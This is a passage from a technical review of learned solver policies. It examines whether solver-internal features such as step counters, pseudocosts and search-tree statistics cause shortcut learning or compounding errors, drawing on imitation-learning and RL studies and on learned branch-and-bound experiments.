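For DAgger itself, the guarantee also includes a constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Wrongly stopping a solver is a permanent mistake, while a poorly chosen step size may add only a few steps.

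DAgger can be impractical with human experts, who would have to label many unfamiliar situations. The expert for a solver is often another program, such as strong branching, so the extra labels take only computing time. But the examples still come from episodes of the training length. If the test episodes are ten times as long, they can reach situations that never came up in training, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover those.

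The quadratic bound on compounding errors is a worst case. Spencer and colleagues show that if the policy reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, the loss is at most the smaller of T C u e and T² e. An expert whose runs include many bad situations therefore protects better against compounding errors than one that almost always stays on a good path.

Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions. If the expert is also deterministic and the policy uses the same rule at every step, the gap in total reward between the policy and the expert grows at most linearly with the horizon, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed limit. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot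 and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap didn't grow in longer episodes.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained learners to imitate experts that controlled simulated walking and running bodies. The experts received the full physical state, while the learners received only the last few camera images. Over horizons of 50 to 450 steps, the loss from behaviour cloning increased strongly with episode length, even after adjustment for the larger total reward of longer episodes. The increase was weaker with DAgger. Song and colleagues suggest the main cause is that the learner cannot represent the expert's rule, not a shortage of data.

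Learned solver policies often resemble the learners in this second study. Strong branching works on the full problem, but the policy that copies it receives only a summary φ, so it may be unable to reproduce some of strong branching's decisions. Compounding errors are therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence is indirect because neither study involved a solver.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert's recorded actions are noisy, any method that learns only from fixed recordings can need exponentially more data as the horizon grows. Its upper bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η)ᵀ⁺², where η is the noise level and T is the number of steps. At 5% noise, this factor is about 14 for 50 steps and 187 for 100 steps.

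*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as milder when states and actions are discrete. It cites a proof that, in continuous control, changes to the learning procedure alone can't rule out exponential error growth. By analogy, a policy that sets a step size may be more prone to compounding errors than one that picks a variable from a list, but these results concern control tasks and may not carry over to solvers.

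### Effects mistaken for causes

Many internal features reflect a problem's difficulty or the solver's earlier decisions. A high step count, for example, may mean that the problem is hard or that the solver made poor choices, but changing the counter from 100 to 1,000 by hand wouldn't change the best action. Such a feature can still predict the best action well, as long as the process that connects them doesn't change.

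In an invented example, a solver has a quick strategy that is best for easy problems and a thorough one that is best for hard problems, and 20% of the training problems are hard. Runs pass 1,000 steps on 90% of the hard problems and 5% of the easy ones, so 82% of the runs that get that far are on hard problems. The policy learns to switch to the thorough strategy at step 1,000.

The test problems include the same share of hard ones, but the easy ones are now longer, and 90% of them also pass 1,000 steps. Only 20% of the runs that reach this point are on hard problems, so switching to the thorough strategy there is wrong in 80% of cases. No problem has become harder, and 1,000 steps is well within the training range, but the change in length alone has removed the connection between step count and difficulty. Progress per step might still have tracked difficulty, because slow progress is a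 more direct reason to use the thorough strategy.

Features that reflect past decisions can mislead a policy for a similar reason. In a tree search, a move may have many visits partly because a learned policy directed the search towards it. If the policy treats those visits as evidence that the move is good, it is partly relying on its own earlier preference. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies policies that mistake effects of an expert's actions for causes of those actions. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term "policy confounding" for false correlations that an RL policy's own behaviour creates.

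### When internal features are harmless

A feature does not mislead a policy in this way if the training data covers the values that occur in the test episodes and the right action for each value is the same as in training, so that q(a* | φ) = p(a* | φ). A policy that has learned the right action for each value will then still choose correctly. If the policy makes some errors, its error rate at each value of φ stays the same, but its total loss can still rise because longer episodes contain more decisions or because difficult values are more common.

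Training data has to cover combinations of feature values, as well as the range of each feature. In integer programming, the bound gap is the difference between the value of the best solution so far and the best value that could still be possible, and it normally shrinks during a run. Training data may contain large gaps at step 10 and small gaps at step 900, but no large gap at step 900. A harder problem can easily produce that combination, and checking the range of each feature separately would not show that it is missing from the training data.

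The evidence tally in the price-prediction problem from the previous section illustrates the condition on meaning. Given the fee and the number of pieces still available, the tally is all the program needs to decide whether to collect more evidence. It doesn't matter how quickly the program reached a tally of five to three, or which pieces came first. But if the evidence in the test problems were less reliable, the same tally would justify less confidence, and the best decision could change.

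Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026) report in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* a case in which solver-internal features worked well on larger problems. They trained a small network to adjust COSMO, a numerical optimiser that improves a candidate solution step by step. The network receives the current candidate and its residuals, which measure how far the candidate is from meeting the optimality conditions. Training used 100 problems of each type and runs of 100 to 400 iterations.

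The learned policies needed up to 60 times fewer iterations than a tuned version of COSMO. Without retraining, they were still two to five times faster on problems up to ten times larger. Residuals may transfer well because they approach zero near a solution whatever the problem's size, and because a long run that converges passes through values similar to those in a short one. The evidence for this is indirect, since the comparison with tuned COSMO doesn't isolate the contribution of the residuals.

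## What has reinforcement learning shown about policies that rely on shortcuts?

A shortcut is an input that predicts the right action during training without being a reason to take it. Experiments in RL and imitation learning show that policies readily learn shortcuts, and that removing an input sometimes improves results. These experiments mostly concern what an agent observes, such as an on-screen clock, or what it remembers, such as its last action. None tests a solver's own statistics, so they support the mechanisms in the previous section only by analogy. However, several compare matched policies with and without a suspect input, which studies of solvers rarely do.

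### Policy confounding

Suau and colleagues illustrate policy confounding with Frozen T-Maze, a small grid world. The agent sees a green or purple signal only in the first cell and has to remember it while walking to one of two goals at the far end. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1.

A trained agent takes the upper route after one signal and the lower route after the other. Its location then shows which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. This habit fails if something pushes the agent onto the other route.

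The formal definition compares what the policy experiences with what could happen. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy actually uses, which may be less than it receives. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of what comes next differ in the same way. The left side is the expected reward in situations that the policy itself reaches. The do-operator on the right comes from causal inference. It means setting Φ(s) by hand and considering every state with that value, including those the policy never visits.

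In the maze, suppose Φ is the agent's location alone. Under the trained policy, reaching the green goal always gives a reward of +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If we place the agent there by hand, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The reward at the same location therefore depends on whether the policy or we put the agent there, which means the policy has confounded Φ.

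A solver policy could learn a similar shortcut. Suppose it uses an instance feature at the start to choose between two strategies, each of which produces a search tree with a recognisable shape. From then on, it could ignore the feature and infer the problem type from the tree. If an unusual instance produced the wrong shape, the policy would infer the wrong type.

Another example from the paper is closer to a progress counter. An agent that always starts in the same cell and follows the same route could receive both its location and the step number. The step number then determines the location, so the policy can act on the step number alone. A single unexpected delay would make its later actions come too early. Suau and colleagues analyse this example mathematically but do not train an agent on it.

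Their experiments used Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds, with ten training runs per setting. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key before opening a door, and the test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the test forces the agent into a row that its usual route avoids. Suau and colleagues call these tests out-of-trajectory because the agent must follow paths that were possible in the training environment but it had stopped taking.

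The study compared two standard RL algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from episodes of the current policy, while DQN also learns from stored episodes from earlier policies. PPO's test return rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on a route, although its training return stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both the training and test versions.

The variety of the training data seems to explain the difference. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN also deteriorated when its record held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, but it recovered when it continued to take 10% of its actions at random. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in Frozen T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but was not enough in Key2Door.

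Suau and colleagues also swapped the signal in the PPO agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect in a cell near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. The agent had correctly learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it there, so further training on the same episodes made the policy more fragile.

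These are small worlds designed to expose the problem, and the paper does not establish how common it is in realistic tasks. The tests also change the agent's path without making episodes much longer, so they do not test how policies handle much longer episodes.

### Why the advantage function helps

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common ingredient of RL algorithms reduces policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action the agent tries in proportion to a score. One possible score is the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts V(Φ(s)), the average value of all situations that look the same to the policy:

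A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Suau proves that this equals

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all the cases that look the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. The first factor is close to 0 for very common cases and close to 1 for rare ones.

Key2Door shows the effect. In this version, the agent can observe whether it has the key. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, minus 0.01 per step. The table shows the scores for moving right, towards the door, from the last cell if the policy uses only the agent's location.

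| Probability of the best action | Visits with the key | Q with key | Advantage with key | Q without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

When Q is the score, every successful visit makes the policy more likely to move right, and a mistake without the key scores 0, so it causes no correction. If the advantage is used instead, successful visits soon have almost no effect, while each rare mistake causes a large correction that pushes the policy to keep using the key as an input.

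The two scores lead to the same update on average over unlimited samples, but their updates can differ in practice because a training batch is small and may contain few or no visits without the key.

In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained with advantages did well on both the training and test versions, while those trained with Q did poorly on the tests. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, gave similar results. Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

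PPO failed in the earlier study even though it normally uses advantages. Most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, and Suau suggests that this removes their protective effect. Agents trained with rescaled advantages did fail the Key2Door test.

This remedy is easy to apply, but Suau tested it only in the same three grid worlds and doesn't claim that it guarantees a policy based on true causes. It also needs training data that includes some of the rare cases, so it can't help with step counts beyond the training range.

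### A timer on the screen

The closest parallel to a progress counter is the on-screen timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game and tested them on 11 new ones. The agents received the screen image, including a scoreboard in one corner that contains the timer. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agents' decisions highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds.

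An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) sets this benchmark's reward for reaching the end of a level at 9,000, so the agent got more than halfway on average without seeing the character or any obstacle. This was possible because the game is deterministic, so the same actions at the same times lead to the same result.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The table shows the rewards on new levels for two network designs.

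| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1052 | 1141 | +8% |
| IMPALA | 1130 | 1250 | +11% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so these gains are probably not noise. They are a reversal in the sense defined earlier.

However, rewards fell from 5,000 on the training levels to about 1,100 on the new ones, and hiding the scoreboard recovered only 2% to 3% of this loss. The rectangle used to hide it also covered more than the timer, and the test levels were new rather than longer. The experiment shows that a timer can harm generalisation, but most of the failure had other causes.

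Song and colleagues model the problem by splitting each observation into two parts. One part, f(s), has the same meaning on every level, like the position of an enemy. The other, g(s), depends on the level, like the background at each point. If either part is enough to work out the best action, then every mixture

a = α a_f + (1 − α) a_g

gives the same result on a single training level, where a_f and a_g are the actions computed from f and g. Only α = 1 works on all levels, but the training reward gives no reason to prefer it.

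The effect was tested in a linear control problem with 100 inputs shared across levels and, by default, 1,000 level-specific inputs. The gap between training and test results grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. In a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent provably cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy. By analogy, adding many internal statistics to a solver policy could increase the risk of a similar gap, even if each statistic has only a small influence.

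*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deliberately creates a similar shortcut by adding a frame-counting progress bar to a deterministic version of Pong. An agent could play well by watching only the bar, but this strategy should fail from a new starting position.

Shortcuts like these can go unnoticed in normal play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers trained agents to predict an expert's choices from game screens with added pixels that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. After 3 million frames, both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

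### When more information makes imitation worse

Imitation learning has a similar problem with inputs that reveal the expert's past actions. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. Such a policy predicts the recorded driving well, because the light is almost always on while the driver brakes, but on the road it never starts to brake.

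Tests of this causal confusion used five simulated tasks, including Pong, a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar) and a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper). One policy received the normal observations, and a second also received the previous action. Both had the same network design and learned from the same expert recordings. With the extra input, policies needed many more recordings to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

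The paper reproduces a similar result from a driving study by Wang and colleagues. Adding the car's past positions improved the prediction of held-out driving, lowering perplexity, a measure of error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the policy drove about half as far (145 instead of 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 instead of 1.3). These comparisons are direct evidence that an additional input can harm an imitation policy, and that measuring accuracy on recorded decisions can't detect the harm. This matters for solver policies that learn by copying an expert such as strong branching.

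As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues search for the subset of inputs that the policy should use. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten inputs, so training a separate policy for each would be expensive. Their method has three steps:

1. A single network learns to imitate the expert while random subsets of its inputs are hidden, and it also receives a list of which inputs are visible.
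2. The network runs in the environment with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each input adds to or takes away from the return.
3. The search increasingly favours subsets with high estimated returns and finally selects the best one.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search based on measured returns found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that compares whole trajectories, needed about 1,500 episodes to do equally well in Hopper. Using the network from the first step with all inputs visible also helped, but much less. Another version of the search, which used expert labels instead of returns, needed far fewer labels than DAgger in MountainCar and Hopper but did not work in the Atari games.

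The search works best when each input represents one distinct quantity. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert labels. Solver features are usually separate numbers already, so the method should be easier to apply to them. But the trial runs would have to include long or hard episodes, because relying on a step counter may improve returns on problems like those in training.

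### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of causal confusion in which the policy repeats its previous action. The car that keeps braking, from the previous section, is one example. Another is a policy trained on a recording of a driver who waits at a red light for 99 time steps and accelerates at the 100th. If the policy copies the last action, it is wrong at only one step of the recording, but in use it would never start the car.

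The researchers tested six simulated robots. The policies received joint positions but not velocities, so they needed at least two successive observations to estimate velocity. To check whether the policies were copying their earlier actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitation policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and in Hopper the prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn lower rewards relative to the expert.

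| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two observations with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so removing it would usually have made the policy worse. But the results with the remedy show that the ordinary policies were using the observation badly. An input can help overall and still provide a harmful shortcut, and comparing policies with and without the input would show only the net effect.

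The remedy keeps the history but removes some information about the previous action from it. An encoder network summarizes the observations, and a second network uses the summary to choose the next action. An adversary is trained to predict the previous action from the summary and the correct next action, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing information that the two actions share doesn't make the prediction harder, because the adversary already has the next action. The encoder therefore has no incentive to remove this shared information, which the policy needs. A further penalty limits how much information the summary contains.

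The reward in Hopper fell from 1086 to 322 when the adversary did not receive the next action as an input, probably because the encoder then removed too much information. The policy trained with the adversary but without the further penalty had about eleven times the ordinary policy's error on recorded Hopper actions, but it earned more than twice the reward (683 compared with 293).

Wen and colleagues' method needs no new expert labels or trial runs, but the designer has to know which variable causes the shortcut. They report no significant improvement yet on tasks with image inputs. With 1,000 expert labels, DAgger did much better than their method in some tasks, scoring 2170 in Walker2d. DAgger may therefore be the simpler choice for solvers, where labels are often easy to obtain.

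### Causal error or distribution shift?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal explanation. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, and it is a problem when it is missing from the data. Spencer and colleagues argue that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues have no hidden confounder, because the policy could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation, a sufficiently flexible policy would learn to ignore the brake light.

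On this view, the policy fails because it was trained on too little data or its model is too simple, and its mistakes make the failure worse by changing its later inputs. The result is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the right action for each input does not.

The two explanations conflict less than the dispute suggests, because they can describe the same failure using different sets of inputs. In Frozen T-Maze, the right action for a given location and signal never changes, so an agent that slips on the ice faces covariate shift. But the trained policy uses only the location, and the right action for a given location changes.

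The remedy depends on whether the cause is covariate shift or a misleading input. For covariate shift, the policy needs training data that better matches the situations it reaches. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to find those situations, then adjusting the training on existing expert recordings to match. This requires no new expert labels, but the recordings must already cover those situations. For a misleading input, the designer should instead remove or restrict the input.

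Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) defend the causal explanation in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They keep a large robot-control model fixed and train a small network to correct its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. The small network's training target is a_h − a_b, the operator's action minus the large model's action. The robot then carries out a_b + Δ, where Δ is the small network's output.

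It seems natural to give the small network a_b as an input, but Guo and colleagues show that this defeats the purpose. The training error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h.

If the network receives a_b, it can cancel a_b exactly, so learning the correction becomes equivalent to learning the operator's entire action from scratch. The proposed solution is to leave out a_b and give the network only the size of the movement a_b would cause.

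They tested this in a simulated task where a robot places a soft pad on a target.

| Policy | Success rate | Average overlap with target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Correction without a_b as an input | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Correction with a_b as an input | 40.0% | 50.9% |

The 55-point difference between the two corrections is strong evidence that the extra input was harmful. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that the correction with this input was worse than no correction, because that correction had higher average overlap. The success rates are also consistent with 40 trials per policy, and with so few trials a difference of 17.5 points could be due to chance.

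Guo and colleagues argue that more data would not remove this shortcut. But their proof shows only that the problem becomes ordinary imitation of the operator, which more data usually improves. They also attribute the failure to a small network's inability to learn the whole task from a few takeovers. This explanation agrees with Spencer and colleagues, who blame limited data and limited models, even though removing an input is what fixed the problem.

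Guo and colleagues treat the choice between the two names as secondary. According to their review of earlier work, DAgger is a general but resource-intensive fix. Otherwise, each known case has needed its own fix, and no one has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Their successful network still received the current time step as an input. They did not test it without the time step or on longer episodes, so their results do not show whether a progress counter would cause similar problems.

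## Do solver-state features help or hurt learned branching?

Solver-state features improved learned branching in the best test so far, a matched comparison on unfamiliar integer programs. The policy with extra statistics about the search produced smaller search trees than the one without them, and its advantage was greater on new problems than on the training problems. It is less clear whether this benefit holds in much longer searches, because researchers have mostly varied the features and search length in separate experiments.

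### How branch and bound works

An integer program asks for the best values of a set of variables under linear constraints, where some or all of the variables have to be whole numbers. Suppose a van can carry at most four machines and nine tonnes. A large machine weighs three tonnes and earns 5, while a small one weighs one tonne and earns 2. With x large and y small machines, the task is to maximise 5x + 2y subject to

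x + y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 9.

Branch and bound first drops the whole-number requirement. The simplified problem, called the linear relaxation, is easy to solve. Its solution is 2.5 large machines and 1.5 small ones, which would earn 15.5. No load of whole machines can earn more, so 15.5 is an upper bound.

The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two. If it picks x, one subproblem requires x ≤ 2 and the other x ≥ 3. The best solution of the relaxation is two machines of each kind when x ≤ 2 (earning 14) and three large machines when x ≥ 3 (earning 15). Both solutions are in whole numbers, so the search ends with an answer of 15. The search tree has three nodes: the original problem and its two subproblems.

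If the solver picks y instead, the subproblem with y ≥ 2 again gives 14, but the one with y ≤ 1 gives 2.67 large machines and a bound of 15.33. This subproblem might contain a load worth more than 14, so the solver can't discard it and has to split again, and the tree grows to five nodes. Real problems can need millions of branching decisions, and a single bad one can double the size of the tree, according to *Parameterizing Branch-and-Bound Search Trees to Learn Branching Policies* (Zarpellon, Jo and colleagues, 2020).

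Strong branching solves both relaxations for every candidate variable before choosing. A common version multiplies the two changes in the bound:

score(x) = (15.5 − 14) × (15.5 − 15) = 0.75

score(y) = (15.5 − 15.33) × (15.5 − 14) = 0.25.

*Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse et al., 2019) compared strong branching with the default rule of SCIP, an open-source solver. On medium-sized set-covering problems, strong branching needed 171 nodes to the default rule's 1,741, but it took 411 seconds instead of 60.

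Pseudocosts are estimates based on earlier branchings, and they take less computation. In the example, moving x from 2.5 down to 2 lowered the bound by 1.5, or 3 per unit, and moving it up to 3 lowered the bound by 0.5, or 1 per unit. If x had the value 1.2 in a later subproblem of a larger search, the solver would estimate a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from rounding down and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from rounding up. The solver averages these rates over all previous branchings on the same variable.

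Early in a search, the solver has few records from which to compute pseudocosts. Reliability branching uses strong branching for a variable until the solver has branched on it often enough, and then switches to pseudocosts (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*). SCIP's default rule combines this method with several other scores. The best hand-written rules therefore already depend on solver-internal features and account for their unreliability early in the search.

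### Which inputs describe the problem and which the solver

Gasse and colleagues and Zarpellon and colleagues chose very different inputs for their policies. The table lists the main ones.

| What the input describes | Gasse and colleagues | Zarpellon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The original problem | Objective and constraint coefficients, variable types | Logical links between variables |
| The current subproblem | Variable's value in the relaxation, its fractional part, which constraints are tight | Variable's value in the relaxation, share of variables that are candidates, quality of the node's bound |
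| The search so far | Variable's value in the best solution found, its average over past solutions, how long it has been inactive | Pseudocosts, past conflicts, tree shape, open subproblems, progress of the bounds |

Only the inputs in the first row are instance features. The others are solver-internal, and some depend more on the policy than others. A subproblem's relaxation is the same however the solver reached it, at least if its solution is unique. The search record also depends on the route the solver took, so earlier branching choices affect it directly.

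Zarpellon and colleagues describe each candidate variable with 25 numbers and the whole tree with 61. They avoided explicitly using the problem's coefficients because they wanted one policy for problems with nothing obvious in common, such as planning a mine and scheduling trains. A coefficient of 7 has no shared meaning across such problems, but a variable that has often tightened the bound plays a similar role in all of them.

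### A graph network on larger problems of the same kind

Gasse and colleagues represent an integer program as a graph with one node for each variable and one for each constraint. An edge connects a variable to each constraint it appears in. A neural network passes information from the variables to the constraints and back, then scores each variable. The same network can run on graphs of any size.

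The learned policy was trained to imitate strong branching on small problems, separately for each of four problem classes, with 100,000 recorded decisions per class. The tests used new problems of the same size ("easy") and larger ones ("medium" and "hard"), with 100 runs at each level and a one-hour limit. The table gives average solving times in seconds, with the learned policy first and SCIP's default rule second.

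| Problem class | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 6.6 / 9.0 | 42 / 60 | 1,490 / 1,677 |
| Combinatorial auction | 1.9 / 2.7 | 10 / 17 | 114 / 136 |
| Facility location | 22 / 27 | 121 / 156 | 563 / 632 |
| Independent set | 6.4 / 8.8 | 193 / 111 | 2,024 / 2,046 |

In set covering, the learned policy's trees grew from 134 nodes on easy problems to about 30,000 on hard ones, making episodes more than 200 times as long. On the hard problems, it still needed 37% fewer nodes than the default rule and solved 70 within the hour, while the default rule solved 65. The policy's inputs included several search statistics, so these evidently don't prevent a policy from working in far longer episodes.

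The learned policy did worse on independent set problems, which ask for the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them. It solved 82 of the 100 medium runs, while the default rule solved all of them. On the hard problems, it solved 29 and the default rule solved 42. Its average time on the hard problems looks competitive only because an unsolved run counts as one hour, however much longer it would have taken.

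Gasse and colleagues also saw performance drop in early experiments with "huge" problems. A policy trained on medium problems did well on the huge ones, which suggests that the training range caused the drop. But they never trained a policy without the search statistics, and problem size and search length changed together, so the drop could come from any of the inputs or from the network itself.

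An ablation of the network's design shows how easily such a weakness can go unnoticed. One version averaged the messages a node received from its neighbours, which removes information about how many neighbours there are. The standard version added the messages and rescaled the sum with fixed constants. Both versions matched strong branching's choice about 65% of the time and needed 134 nodes on easy problems. On hard problems, the averaging version needed 10% more nodes and was the fastest of three variants in only 6 of 70 solved runs, compared with 42 for the standard version.

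### Adding the state of the search tree

Zarpellon and colleagues trained two kinds of policy. NoTree receives only the 25 numbers for each candidate, while TreeGate also receives the 61 numbers about the tree. In TreeGate, a second network converts the tree numbers into gates between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies one unit of the network that scores the candidates, so a gate near 0 switches that unit off. The tree state therefore changes how much each property of a variable counts at that stage of the search, but it can't favour a particular variable by itself.

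The data came from 27 varied problems in public collections, 19 for training and 8 for testing. The policies learned to imitate SCIP's default branching rule. Some training runs began with up to 15 random branchings to reach situations that this rule would rarely produce, an idea similar in purpose to DAgger.

| Measure | NoTree | TreeGate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert, training problems in new runs | 77.7% | 84.3% | +6.6 points |
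| Agreement with the expert, new problems | 64.0% | 83.7% | +19.7 points |
| Average nodes, training problems | 834 | 760 | −9% |
| Average nodes, new problems | 3,069 | 2,239 | −27% |

By either measure, the tree state helped about three times as much on new problems as on familiar ones. If TreeGate had mainly learned shortcuts specific to the training problems, its advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

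The researchers picked these two policies by their node counts on all 27 problems, including the test problems, which could make the results look better than they should. But they also report the other leading candidates, and all four TreeGate policies needed fewer nodes on the test problems (2,239 to 2,849) than any of the five NoTree policies (3,069 to 4,602), so TreeGate's advantage doesn't depend on which policies they picked.

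This is direct evidence that tree statistics can improve generalisation to unfamiliar problems. It doesn't show how a policy would perform without any solver-internal features, because NoTree still receives pseudocosts and other records of the search.

The results for individual test problems also give a little information about length. The table orders the problems by the number of nodes that SCIP's default rule needed, which measures length independently of the two policies.

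| Test problem | Default rule | NoTree | TreeGate | Change from tree state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ns1830653 | 3,489 | 6,422 | 5,812 | −10% |
| neos11 | 2,618 | 3,326 | 3,223 | −3% |
| neos18 | 2,439 | 15,612 | 10,374 | −34% |
| seymour1 | 866 | 3,202 | 1,647 | −49% |
| rail507 | 543 | 9,623 | 3,779 | −61% |
| map18 | 270 | 458 | 576 | +26% |
| mine-166-5 | 175 | 3,438 | 4,996 | +45% |
| nu25-pr12 | 21 | 357 | 87 | −76% |

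The tree state helped on the five longest problems, and both of its losses were on short ones. The first three problems are longer than any training problem, none of which averaged more than about 1,160 nodes. Eight problems are too few to establish a pattern, and each differs from the training problems in many ways besides length. Still, there is no sign here that the tree state becomes harmful as searches grow.

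Zarpellon and colleagues also trained Gasse and colleagues' graph network on their own data. The graph network reached the one-hour limit in 24 of 135 runs, while NoTree and TreeGate solved every problem. It agreed with its expert on only 15% of test decisions, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because its expert was strong branching.

This failure is weak evidence about instance features in general. The graph network was designed to train on thousands of similar problems, but here it had only 19 varied ones. It also received its own search statistics. On neos11, it needed about half as many nodes as TreeGate.

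### A successor trained by trial and error

*Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2025) kept the same 25 and 61 features but replaced imitation with RL. Its policy, TGPPO, learns with PPO from its own searches. The reward depends mainly on how many nodes TGPPO needs relative to SCIP's default rule, and partly on progress on the bounds. TGPPO was trained on 25 problems and tested on 66 others.

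The researchers divided the test problems into an easy half, which every policy except random branching solved within an hour, and a hard half. They compared policies by node count on the easy problems and by primal-dual integral on the hard ones. The primal-dual integral adds up the gap between the best solution and the bound over time, so lower is better. T-BranT, the strongest earlier learned policy in the comparison, also keeps a record of the features at previous branchings.

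| Policy | Easy: problems won by TGPPO | Easy: average nodes | Hard: problems won by TGPPO | Hard: average integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGPPO | – | 1,589 | – | 2,945 |
| T-BranT | 79% | 1,318 | 91% | 2,923 |
| Network of Zarpellon and colleagues | 73% | 1,671 | 69% | 2,939 |
| SCIP's default rule | 18% | 731 | 47% | 1,982 |

TGPPO beat T-BranT on most problems but had a worse average on both the easy and the hard ones, because its wins were mostly modest and some of its losses were severe. On the easy problems it won, it typically used about 14% fewer nodes. On those it lost, its trees were at least 2.5 times as large as T-BranT's. For example, it used 54,058 nodes against T-BranT's 7,295 on neos-504674, and 11,264 against 2,084 on neos-512201. On the hard problem neos13, its integral was 25 times T-BranT's. The averages don't support the paper's conclusion that TGPPO achieves markedly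 lower integrals on hard problems.

Some individual results call for caution. On nw04, T-BranT needed one node and TGPPO needed 1,315, but a one-node tree contains no branching decisions, so the policies' choices can't explain the difference. Three results in the neos-950242 row match, to two decimal places, those that Zarpellon and colleagues report for neos11, so at least one label is probably wrong.

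The losses on easy problems do not cluster in long searches, since the default rule needed fewer than 130 nodes in half of these cases. Ben Mhamed and colleagues also did not train a version without the tree features, so we cannot tell from the wins or losses what those features contributed.

### Why transfer to new problems may not extend to longer searches

The features of Zarpellon and colleagues probably transfer well because most of them are relative. A raw pseudocost of 40 may be high on one problem and low on another. TreeGate instead receives

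1 − 1 / (1 + s/s̄),

where s is the variable's pseudocost score and s̄ is the average over all variables (or 0.1 if that is larger). A variable with an average score gets 0.5 on any problem, and one with three times the average gets 0.75. Other features divide the current depth by the maximum depth so far, or the number of open nodes by the number explored.

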